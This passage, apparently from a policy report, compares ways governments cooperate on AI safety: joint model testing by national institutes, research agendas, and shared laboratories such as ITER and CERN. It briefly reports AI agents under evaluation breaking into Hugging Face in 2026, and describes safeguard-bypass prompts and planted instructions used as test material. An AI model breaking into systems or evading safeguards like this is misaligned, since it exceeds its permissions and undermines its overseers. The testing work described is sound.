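A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to use. A government can therefore comment on the draft through its nominee but cannot veto any of it. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, which gives governments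 less to object to.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States then declined to back the second edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February 2026. China and the other 28 countries stayed. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still gave the number of countries as 30, so the American decision may have come late. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate but makes the change easy to miss.

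The American decision had little visible effect on the content. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities still helped write the report, and companies such as Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the second edition has a narrower scope, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first covered.

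Bengio and colleagues attribute the change to consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel. They also kept the chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A concession to Washington therefore seems unlikely, since a government that wanted a milder report would probably not have asked for more attention to those risks.

It is harder to tell whether governments use the report differently without American support. India's technology minister wrote a foreword, yet the declaration from the New Delhi summit that month did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". American backing would probably not have changed this, because the first edition had it and the Paris summit's statement a few weeks later still left out severe risks.

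The safety report has had a clearer influence on other scientific work. For example, the UN panel's first report uses the phrase "evidence dilemma", which the safety report had already used. The researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 to set priorities for safety research also drew on the safety report. But Bengio helped to lead all three projects, so this influence partly reflects the same group of scientists citing their own work.

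The report's loss was mainly political. In 2025, a diplomat raising its findings with American officials could point out that their government had nominated one of the report's advisers. That was never a strong argument, since the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. A British withdrawal would do more damage, because the UK's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, and someone else would have to pay for that work.

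### How governments control the climate panel's summaries

Governments have much more say over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each major IPCC assessment has a long scientific report and a short summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes three rounds of review, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments alone. According to *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), governments then approve the summary line by line and by consensus.

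Governments have less control over the long report, which they only "accept". According to the IPCC (2024), this means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, though they have not discussed it line by line. After acceptance, the scientists may make only small corrections and changes that keep the report consistent with the approved summary, so a dispute over the summary can still affect the full report.

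In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one such summary. They approved the 36-page text more than 48 hours late, according to Bose and Bomzan (2023), in *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval*. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from the Bulletin's account that major emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the message. A year earlier, Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, reported long arguments between developed and developing countries during a two-week session, partly over the words "losses and damages". Scientists take part in these sessions and can object to wording that the evidence does not support, so a government can more easily delete or soften a true statement than insert a false one.

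Despite this trouble, having governments approve the summary makes the IPCC's conclusions harder for them to dismiss. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that approval makes states active participants and gives them ownership of the summary's content. It is more awkward for a minister to dismiss a sentence that the minister's own delegation approved than to dismiss a scientist's finding.

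The two designs also give a reluctant state different reasons to stay. The United States gave up a veto over future summaries when it withdrew from the IPCC, but little more than a chance to comment when it declined to back the AI report. The AI report is therefore well protected against obstruction, but it offers an unwilling government almost nothing for taking part.

An assessment can also come out faster when governments don't have to approve its text, as is the case for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About two months later, in September, the panel announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Line-by-line approval by governments would have taken longer and would have given the United States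 a say in how the brief described an American company's failings.

### A testing network without China

Assessments can review only existing evidence, and government institutes produce some of it by testing models. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

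China has never been a member of the network. The network built on a statement issued at the 2024 Seoul summit alongside the leaders' declaration, which China had not joined. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese researchers can read what the network publishes, but they do not take part in the joint tests, where members compare methods. This gap is serious because Chinese companies now publish the most capable models that anyone can download.

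In early December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its purpose and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places it in a wider trend. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

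The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, though there is no direct evidence that anyone chose it for that reason. If so, this dilution involved little loss. The network's technical work changed less than its name, since its joint tests had been about measurement methods from the start.

All ten founders, including the United States, were still members in mid-2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They met in Seoul that year and completed the network's first guidance document, intended for independent organisations that evaluate AI. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping useful records. It builds on an American government publication, so the United States has shaped the network's methods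 even where it has done less of the joint work. As the institute describes it, the guidance addresses how to measure a model but does not settle which results should stop a release.

### Three teams test one model

The network's first joint test showed why even the choice of settings needs international agreement. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three public tests they used:

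- GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren.
- SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up.
- MMMLU, which compares a model's abilities across 14 languages.

The institutes knew that the first two tests were probably too easy for the best models, but they wanted to find out whether separate teams could reach the same result. Their experts met every week, recorded their settings and tried two software platforms.

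| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 96.2, after a first result of 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers and reviewed them together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number.

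Once they had corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The share of answers it counted as wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test. Singapore's staff could in principle have found the problem by themselves, but 89.9% was a plausible score, and they would have had little reason to question it without someone else's 96.4% to compare it with.

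The reading-comprehension scores differed because the teams gave the model different amounts of help, not because any team made a mistake. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, although Singapore added four examples. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one.

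Such differences would matter a great deal for any agreement based on thresholds, such as those the ministers in Seoul had planned. Suppose governments agreed that a model scoring above 80 on some test needed extra safeguards. With results like these, the American institute would report that the model had scored above 80, while the British and Singaporean institutes would honestly report that it had not. Governments would need to agree on the test procedure as well as the threshold.

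Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written the worked examples in English for all 14 languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could help make the testing fairer.

### Native speakers check an AI judge

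The second exercise followed that advice. Singapore led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. The United States did not. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

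The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. Most were designed to get help with crime, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations, or to bypass the models' safeguards. Another AI model rated the answers, and people who knew the language then checked its ratings. The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy the models did worse in English than in several other languages. The AI judge was less reliable than the overall results might suggest, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute with no Japanese speakers would have had to rely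 on the judge's ratings of the Japanese answers.

Reviewers also used local knowledge to find faults in the questions. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noticed that one prompt about breaching copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would have been legal there. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concluded that teams should agree on grading criteria in advance, since even reviewers of a single language had found room for different interpretations.

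These findings are tentative because they come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few reviewers. But the disagreement with the AI judge is large enough in several languages to make the main point convincing.

### From chatbots to agents

The same nine participants then tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. They published the results in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the UK led the work on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

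In the first part, an agent could pass by refusing a malicious request, ignoring a harmful instruction planted in a file, or asking for clarification instead of sending private data to the wrong person. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. The highest rate for any language was 57%.

Those numbers include more than dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such failures. AI judges and humans again disagreed often, at rates of 15% to 41% depending on the judge and language.

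In the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian teams ran two models on 40 professional-level security challenges and 79 mostly easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They varied the settings to see which ones mattered. To their surprise, most had little effect, and the choice of challenges mattered most. Doubling the text a model could process on each task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), hardly helped.

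Three more institutes, from Canada, Kenya and South Korea, joined the analysis, which found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look worse at hacking than it is. In a safety test, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a government to believe the model is harmless.

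The work went ahead without the United States. The teams used a version of the harder challenges that the American institute had published, so the United States still supplied a public good to the project. The other participants lost the experience of the institute's staff and, potentially, its help in getting access to new models from American companies. The first two exercises used only models that anyone could download. Institutes can share such models more easily, but governments learn less from testing them about what the leading companies will release next.

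Members can also continue testing in smaller groups. In the third exercise, agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with their own joint test, without needing new members or the rest of the network.

### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese researchers are not part of the network, but they worked with Americans on a shared research agenda in Singapore. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss which problems in AI safety most needed research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined existing agendas from companies, governments and academics, and was revised after several rounds of comments. It covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

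"Consensus" has a much looser meaning here than in the Geneva weapons talks. The writers looked for points on which researchers broadly agreed. Governments could not block any of the text, and they took on no obligations by sending participants.

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had 14 members, five of them from institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. Contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and a Chinese state research academy also contributed, but no American government body appears in the list of contributors. Private researchers can keep the two leading AI states in contact when officials stay away, but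 they cannot commit public money or give foreign scientists access to a government laboratory.

The new edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for failures that prevention doesn't stop. It gave more attention to downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, and to models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than its task requires and that people should always be able to interrupt it. The companion report draws on rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, so developers in any of these places can see where the principles match their local requirements and guidance.

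The first Singapore Consensus led to a second meeting, a more specific agenda and some practical advice. That is useful, particularly between countries whose governments share little, but the agenda has no research budget of its own and nobody has to follow it. Deciding which projects rivals could safely carry out together is harder than deciding which problems deserve study.

The 2026 edition also acknowledges limits to what more research can achieve. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use the best ones. Even when scientists from rival countries agree on which methods are best, only governments can require companies to use them.

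## Shared laboratories and pooled research funds

Governments that test an AI model together can each keep their own staff, computers and budget. Those that build a shared laboratory or pay into a common research fund depend much more on one another. They may be able to fund research that none of them could afford alone, but a member that stops paying or has to leave can delay work that all the others need.

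### What members agree before they build

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how much a large joint programme has to settle in advance. Its seven members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The rules below come from the agreement attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), and the cost shares come from ITER.

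| Question | ITER's answer |
|---|---|
| Who can join? | Any state or international organisation, if every existing member agrees |
| What does each member pay? | The EU pays 45.6% of construction costs and the others 9.1% each, about nine-tenths of it in components instead of cash |
| Who gets the contracts? | Each member supplies its own components through a domestic agency |
| Who decides? | Unanimity for the total budget, cost shares and new members; on most other matters, votes weighted by contribution if consensus fails |
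| Who can use the results? | All members, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research and on equal terms for commercial use |
| How does a member leave? | By giving notice once the agreement has been in force for ten years, while still owing its full share of construction; the EU, as host, cannot leave |

Contributing components is politically attractive because most of the money is spent domestically. A 2005 US law requires the US share of ITER's high-technology manufacturing to be at least proportionate to the country's financial contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Companies, universities and laboratories in 46 US states have received some of the money.

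Payment in kind also makes the project fragile. If a member that owes 9.1% in cash stops paying, the others can cover the gap by each paying 10% more. If that member instead owes a magnet that the reactor cannot run without, extra cash cannot quickly replace it, and that part of the project becomes a weakest-link good.

The Congressional Research Service lists the division of components among several partners as one cause of ITER's delays, along with technical complexity, poor management and the pandemic. The original plan was to finish construction in 2016 for about $10 billion. ITER now expects full operation in 2039, and the cost has roughly doubled.

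Under the rules on results, licences that members have granted one another survive a withdrawal, so a state that leaves can keep using what it has already learned. The main deterrent to leaving is therefore the state's unpaid share of construction costs.

### The United States leaves ITER, returns and falls behind

The United States left ITER in 1998, before any agreement bound it to the project. Congress ordered the withdrawal, and Europe, Russia and Japan continued with a cheaper design and slightly lower technical goals, according to the National Academies. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) reports that the United States had objected to the projected cost and the management. It announced its return in January 2003, after the others had at least partly addressed its concern about cost.

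That history fits the bargaining explanation of withdrawal better than the current American exit from UNESCO does. But it doesn't prove that leaving led to the cheaper design, because the remaining partners had their own reasons to save money and had fewer contributors.

In 2003, American officials expected to pay about $500 million over eight years to rejoin ITER, according to Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration*. The latest estimate of the American share is $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars, several times as much even after inflation.

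Congress then funded ITER unreliably. The president had requested $160 million for ITER for 2008, but Congress at first provided $10.7 million for related research, according to *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007), a notice hosted by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In 2023 dollars, the yearly American budget for ITER has ranged from $37 million in 2008 to $280 million in 2020.

A second shortfall came midway through construction. The United States paid no cash towards the French site in 2016 or 2017 and owed $65 million for those years, according to AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (2018). Its contribution of components was also about $50 million short in 2017. The American office laid off 17 subcontractors and rearranged its work to protect the most urgent deliveries.

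ITER's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, said the other members could not feasibly take over the American components because qualifying a company to build them often takes years. The partners had been able to redraw the plans in 1998, but by 2017 the building was half finished and designed around parts that only American suppliers were ready to make. A state's departure therefore does far more damage once the partners have divided up the hardware.

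The ten-year rule did not prevent the missed payments, because a government can underpay without withdrawing. The United States could not have given notice of withdrawal before October 2017, and leaving would not have cancelled its construction debt. It had nevertheless delivered 60% of its planned components by May 2024, so the missed payments did not become a lasting default.

### CERN ends its cooperation with Russia

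CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was freer than ITER to end cooperation with a partner. Russia was an observer, not a member, and took part through a five-year cooperation agreement. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council decided in December 2023 to let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. CERN's agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024.

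Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) reports that others had to cover Russia's contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and, over time, 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. If CERN's 24 member states had split the yearly sum equally, each would have paid less than 100,000 francs. The Moscow Times (2024) puts the Russian share at about 4.5%.

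People were harder to replace. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. About 90 scientists could stay because they found posts with institutions in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year. Research teams worked to pass on their departing colleagues' tasks and know-how. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought this had worked in most cases, but that there might be exceptions "where science will suffer".

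The exclusion was also incomplete. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute because the institute is legally an international organisation, although Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Existing joint work continues, but CERN and the institute cannot start new projects together. Supporters value the continued contact, while critics such as the Ukrainian physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova point to the institute's links with organisations under sanctions for supplying the Russian military.

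Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* attributes Russia's continued membership to the ITER agreement, which has no article on expulsion and cannot be amended to add one without Russia's ratification. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) adds that Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the project. In June 2026, the council of all seven members "resolved to continue working together" (ITER, 2026).

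Which design is better depends on the project. A rule against expulsion protects members that have spent billions on parts for a common machine, and it keeps the project running through a war. The same rule would be dangerous in an AI laboratory if a member were stealing models or building weapons with them. The laboratory's founders would need to say in advance what justifies suspension and who takes over the suspended member's work.

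CERN also shows that a leading state can contribute without joining. The United States has never been a member, but in 1997 it agreed to provide $531 million for the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. American scientists are now among the collider's largest groups of users. The United States has access to the experiments but no vote in the Council, which may suit a government that wants to take part in the research but dislikes multilateral authority.

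### Britain and Switzerland outside Horizon

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, pools money instead of hardware. It has a budget of €93.5 billion, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, and teams of researchers compete for grants. Countries outside the EU can "associate", which means they pay in and their researchers compete on nearly the same terms as those from member states.

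The EU used association as leverage in unrelated disputes. It kept the United Kingdom out from 2021 until January 2024, for much of that time because of a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. Switzerland lost its association in 2021 after it broke off talks on a wider agreement with the EU, and regained it with effect from January 2025.

British and Swiss researchers could still join many projects at their own governments' expense, but they could not take up grants from the European Research Council (ERC) at home. In 2022 the ERC gave roughly 150 winners in the UK a choice between moving to an eligible country and giving up the grant. Fewer than 20 moved, and the British government replaced the money for those who stayed, so the immediate loss was more of prestige and contacts than of salaries.

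The lost contacts took longer to recover. In 2024, the first year after readmission, British institutions won about €735 million, compared with an average of roughly €1 billion a year in the previous programme. That gap is an imprecise measure of the effect of exclusion, because the 2016 vote to leave the EU had already discouraged some joint applications, and research teams form long before they win a grant.

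The effect on leadership was clearer in an earlier Swiss case. After a 2014 referendum on immigration, the EU admitted Switzerland to only part of its research programme, and the share of projects that Swiss institutions coordinated fell from about 4% to under 1%. Swiss scientists kept working with European partners, but on projects that institutions elsewhere directed.

Excluding a country from a grant fund therefore harms the remaining members less than losing a component supplier harms the members of a reactor project. They lose some good partners and the excluded country's payments, but no project stops because it lacks a part that only that country can supply. This also makes it easier for members to use exclusion as political pressure, so a small country that joins a pooled fund has reason to ask for protection against being excluded over unrelated disputes.

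### Three plans for a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2024 while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, and the Commission has responded with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has designed a much larger institution. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single world laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), with a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

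| | RAISE | CFG's proposal | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members pool | Computing power, data, talent and research grants | Public and private money, and the computing capacity it buys | All AI development above a set amount of computing |
| Who takes part | EU member states and companies | EU countries and some founders from outside, with tiers of membership | Any state that accepts a ban on rival projects, but only vetted researchers |
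| Money | €107 million for a pilot | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | No estimate |
| Position in 2026 | In its pilot phase | Proposal | Proposal |

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) began in November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes it as a "virtual European institute" that coordinates resources across the member states and the private sector, and it has no central laboratory. ERA Portal Austria (2025) lists €75 million for training AI talent and a plan to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion. The programme was still recruiting its academic advisory board in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

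The pilot funding is about 0.3% of what CFG thinks a CERN for AI needs in its first three years. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, critics accuse the Commission of borrowing the name and diluting its meaning. Their criticism of the label is fair, but a network of existing institutes is quicker to set up than a single new laboratory, and if one institute were lost, the others could continue.

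CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes setting up the laboratory as an EU joint undertaking, a public-private body that EU law already allows for research. The EU, participating countries and companies would pay most of the cost, and the laboratory would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computers. CFG wants some founders from outside the EU and "tiered membership" so that others can join later. The institution would still serve European goals, which limits how far it could reassure the US or Chinese government.

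The EU is also funding AI capability more directly. The European Commission's *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* invites European developers to compete to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The contest will select one proposal and is meant to produce a strong European model, so it shares little with CERN beyond public funding.

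### One laboratory for the whole world

Unlike both European plans, MAGIC would shut down competing work. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to stop any training run larger than 10²⁴ operations outside the laboratory. They would also track advanced chips and withhold them from states that refused to sign. The laboratory's staff would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and increase their abilities only after succeeding.

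The consortium would share safe results, such as new medicines, with every signatory, and any country could join the ban. But only a small group of researchers who had passed security checks would see the most sensitive work, in a facility cut off from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore.

This division is sensible because a laboratory open to scientists from every member would be very hard to protect from spies. But a government that gives up its own AI programme has to trust that the people inside will not build something for their own countries first, and it cannot send many observers to check.

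Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, 38 times the limit proposed for MAGIC. Three government institutes tested the model together in 2024, and anyone can download it. MAGIC's designers proposed lowering the limit over time because they expected better methods to let developers do more with less computing. A government that adopted the plan now would instead have to choose between setting a much higher limit and banning many models already in use.

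Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as institutions that keep exclusive control of a technology by concentrating resources. The comparison is weak, because nobody has banned other colliders or reactors. At least 45 private companies are working on fusion, and some researchers expect them to reach many of ITER's technical goals first. CERN and ITER show that rival states can share the cost of a machine too expensive to duplicate, but they are not evidence that states would forbid their own companies to build one.

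The proposal explicitly leaves political feasibility aside. Its most practical suggestion is for the United States and a few other countries to begin with national bans, which could later become a treaty.

How much damage an unwilling member could do to any of these laboratories depends on what it supplies. Advanced chips are more interchangeable than reactor magnets, so the other members could replace missing chips if they had the money and the export licences. If they lost access to an unreleased American model, or to the staff who understood it, they could not buy a replacement. A laboratory that relied on American chips would also be exposed to American export policy even if the United States never joined.

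### A common fund for alignment research

Governments have found it easier to pool grants for safety research than to share a laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control and acting as its developers intend. Canada's AI safety institute was among the first partners, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders.

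OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the project by February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million and it announced about 60 grants in eight countries. The sum is small for a field in which a single training run can cost more, and it is less than a sixth of the $240 million the United States budgeted for ITER in 2024.

The fund is well protected against an unreliable member. If one government withdraws, the next round of grants shrinks, but researchers keep their results and nobody has to redesign a machine. Free-riding also does little harm, since published safety methods are a public good. A greater weakness is the fund's partial dependence on the companies whose models it is meant to make safer. These companies could lose interest in research that is awkward for them, and a larger share of government funding would reduce that risk.

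### What rivals could study together

Canada and the UK do not regard each other as military threats. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses four kinds of joint work between governments that do. The paper rates research on verification and shared protocols as less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

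| Area | What could go wrong | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much computing a training run used | A partner learns about sensitive hardware or plants a hidden flaw that lets it cheat | The method confirms a claim instead of improving the model, and partners can publish the design for others to check |
| Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | The work mostly writes down what everyone already knows |
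| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful | All partners can see how the system is used, and some testing software reveals nothing sensitive |
| Evaluations of a model's abilities | Techniques for drawing out full performance also make models more useful, and tests on weapons can expose secrets | Partners can choose safer subjects, such as false or biased answers |

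These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the risk varies a lot within each area. Hardware verification may require detailed knowledge of another country's chips, while a test of how a model handles Swahili reveals very little. Existing practice also does not match the ranking, since governments have done more joint evaluation than joint verification. This is probably because the institutes doing the evaluations are mostly from friendly countries and have started with models anyone can download.

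Sometimes one side can give a safety method away. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if the other had them. Countries might be able to share a technique that reliably stopped an AI system from copying itself in the same way, as long as it didn't also make the system more capable.

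Private researchers in the United States and China already cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024 with a narrower scope. It now covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. It also adds rules on researcher safety and equal access to data. The agreement does not forbid a separate deal on AI safety or govern most university research, but it offers no ready-made basis for a joint AI laboratory.

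### Whether a shared laboratory speeds up the race

Sceptics object that a laboratory meant to calm competition would intensify it by producing better AI. The proposals give some grounds for this. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC might find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, and that anyone who applied those methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful. They want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

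The European plans are a more immediate concern because they would add a competitor without removing any. Commission official Maria Cristina Russo presented RAISE as a way to outpace the United States and China in AI for science. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can increase the danger.

Suppose three projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of an advanced system. The chance that at least one does is about 14%. Now suppose several governments set up a more careful laboratory, with a 2% chance of the same failure.

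| What happens after the laboratory opens | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| It joins the three existing projects | 16% |
| It joins them, and its published methods cut their risk from 5% to 4% each | 13% |
| It replaces two of them, and the third carries on as before | 7% |
| It replaces two of them, and the third rushes until its own risk is 15% | 17% |
| It replaces all three | 2% |

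The sceptics are right that a shared laboratory adds risk if it merely adds another developer. But making every other developer modestly safer would outweigh that risk, which is a reason to publish safety methods and to be much more careful with anything that improves performance. The Alignment Project has an advantage because it can fund safety methods without training a leading model of its own.

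The case for a monopoly depends almost entirely on who stays outside. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, relies on a worldwide limit on computing to keep the laboratory out of a race. Without that limit, a leading state that refused to join might see the laboratory as a hostile alliance and take more risks to stay ahead. In the example, merging two projects into the laboratory is no longer worthwhile if the outsider's risk exceeds about 12.5%.

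A shared laboratory could also fail in the opposite way. If it needs unanimous approval for its total budget, as ITER does, it may be too slow to influence anyone. Fusion researchers have been able to wait decades for their machine, but AI developers now release leading models several times a year. An AI laboratory with ITER's rules could therefore spend its first years studying systems that nobody used any more, which would not speed up the race much or make it safer.

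## Ways to proceed without an unwilling state

An unwilling state can stop the others only if they need something from it. If they need only its vote, they can move to a forum where it has no veto. If they need it to change what it does, they have to make staying outside less attractive or find terms it will accept.

### A treaty outside the blocked forum

The CCW had disappointed a majority of governments long before the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 its parties agreed by consensus on new limits on landmines, which dozens of governments thought far too weak. Canada hosted a meeting that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegations could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several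 changes, including an exemption for its mines in Korea. The majority refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December without the United States.

Supporters of other treaties have since made similar moves, sometimes very quickly.

| Treaty | Where it stalled | Where states adopted it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | CCW, May 1996 | Oslo, September 1997 | March 1999 |
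| Cluster munitions | CCW, November 2006 | Dublin, May 2008 | August 2010 |
| Arms trade | UN conference, March 2013 | UN General Assembly, April 2013 | December 2014 |
| Nuclear test ban | Conference on Disarmament, August 1996 | UN General Assembly, September 1996 | No |

After the CCW failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway invited the willing states to Oslo. Eighteen months after that failure, 107 of them adopted a treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. Five days later, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

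### How the outsiders behaved

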